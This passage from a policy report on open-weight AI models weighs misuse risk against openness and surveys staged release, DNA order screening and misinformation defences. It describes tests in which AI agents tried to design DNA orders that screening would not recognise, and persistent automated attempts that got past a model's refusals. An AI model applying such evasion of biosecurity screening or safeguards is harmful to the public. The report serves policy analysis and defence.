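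If the lag is still six to twelve months, hosted safeguards can delay misuse by roughly that long. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. With that lag, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between February and August 2027. Anthropic's filters and account checks would not protect against its misuse, so other protections would have to be in place by then.

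### Reasons to publish anyway

Open weights have large benefits, some of them for safety. Many studies of how models work internally require access to the weights. Outsiders can repeat Reflection AI's tests on Beam and look for faults that the company missed, whereas the owner of a hosted model can restrict what outsiders examine. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one to their language.

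Openness also increases competition. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, note that Reflection AI's Beam could give another option to Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or aren't allowed to. Meta had released a larger open-weight model the day before Beam, and both scored below the best Chinese models on one test of computer tasks. Strong open-weight models would therefore have been available even if Reflection AI had withheld Beam.

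The best hosted models come with filters and account monitoring, so an attacker might get more from a slightly weaker open-weight model that always answers than from a better hosted one that refuses. Some commentators still think the added risk is low because open-weight models are worse than the leading hosted ones. An opinion piece in Semafor argued that Kimi K3 posed no threat to American national security because it was neither better nor cheaper than its rivals.

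A reassuring assessment can also go out of date quickly. Semafor cited Kimi K3's weakness at finding security flaws as one reason not to worry. About three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which had a much higher hacking score than its predecessor.

Developers have options between full release and secrecy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes making models more or less open depending on how safe they have been shown to be and how risky the setting is. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners for testing, then became available as a hosted model, and later had its weights published. Staging is useful because a developer can still publish a closed model's weights later, but can't withdraw them once they are public.

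Staged release still depends on someone being willing to halt the release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that, without a universal standard, outsiders have to take a developer's word that its release is safe. It also warns that one serious misuse could turn public opinion against open models, so their supporters also have reason to want careful releases.

### Checking DNA orders

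Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses. Laboratories commonly buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule.

This protection matters more because many specialised design tools are also public. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A chatbot company's filters don't affect someone who uses these tools directly.

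The Belfer Center notes that in 2026 American screening rules were tied to federally funded research. A supplier with no federally funded customers could therefore skip the checks, and a buyer who pays privately could look for such a supplier. Even if 90% of suppliers screened their orders, an attacker would need to find only one that didn't.

Screening software can also miss dangerous orders. Many systems look for similarity to known threats, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that work the same way but look different. In one of Reflection AI's tests, AI agents tried to design orders that screening software wouldn't recognise. AI graders gave Kimi K3 an average score of 46.2% and Beam 27.9%. The test had only ten tasks and nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores don't show how often a real order would get through. But they suggest that suppliers will need to keep improving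 their software as open-weight models improve.

Benchtop machines that make DNA could let some users avoid suppliers, unless the machines also screen what they make. Screening cannot stop people who already have the pathogen, as some of the scientists Anthropic identified apparently did. But it could stop a novice who has a good plan and no samples, whichever model wrote the plan.

### Misinformation after release

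For misinformation, it is already too late to rely on controlling access to models. In the experiments with Llama, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Filtering the training text wouldn't help much either, because writing a persuasive falsehood takes the same skills as writing an honest explanation.

Refusals also fail against persistent users. The security company Gray Swan tested Beam on ten scenarios involving manipulative political or historical content, with up to 200 attempts at each. According to Reflection AI, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could succeed in most scenarios.

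Developers of hosted models can add hidden markers that identify text or images as AI-generated. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out or remove these markers, so platforms can't assume that unmarked content is human-made. This may matter less than it seems, since labels have not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

Social media companies can still look for groups of accounts that appear together, share the same operators or repeat one another's claims, and remove the whole group. This works the same way whether the operators used ChatGPT, a private copy of an open-weight model or paid writers. Removing the accounts also cuts the operation off from its audience.

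Removal often isn't permanent. After DC Weekly was exposed, for example, more sites followed. Enforcement can still make an operation harder to run by forcing it to build a new audience each time, and AI text helps less with that than with filling a new website. But platforms that are too quick to remove accounts for coordination could silence real people who are protesting together.

Correction can help people who have already seen a falsehood, as it did in the conspiracy experiments. Fact-checkers can correct a public post, but the correction usually comes later than in those experiments and reaches only some of the people who saw the post. Falsehoods in private chats are harder to correct, and if someone runs a misleading chatbot on an open-weight model, the model's developer can't check the conversations either.
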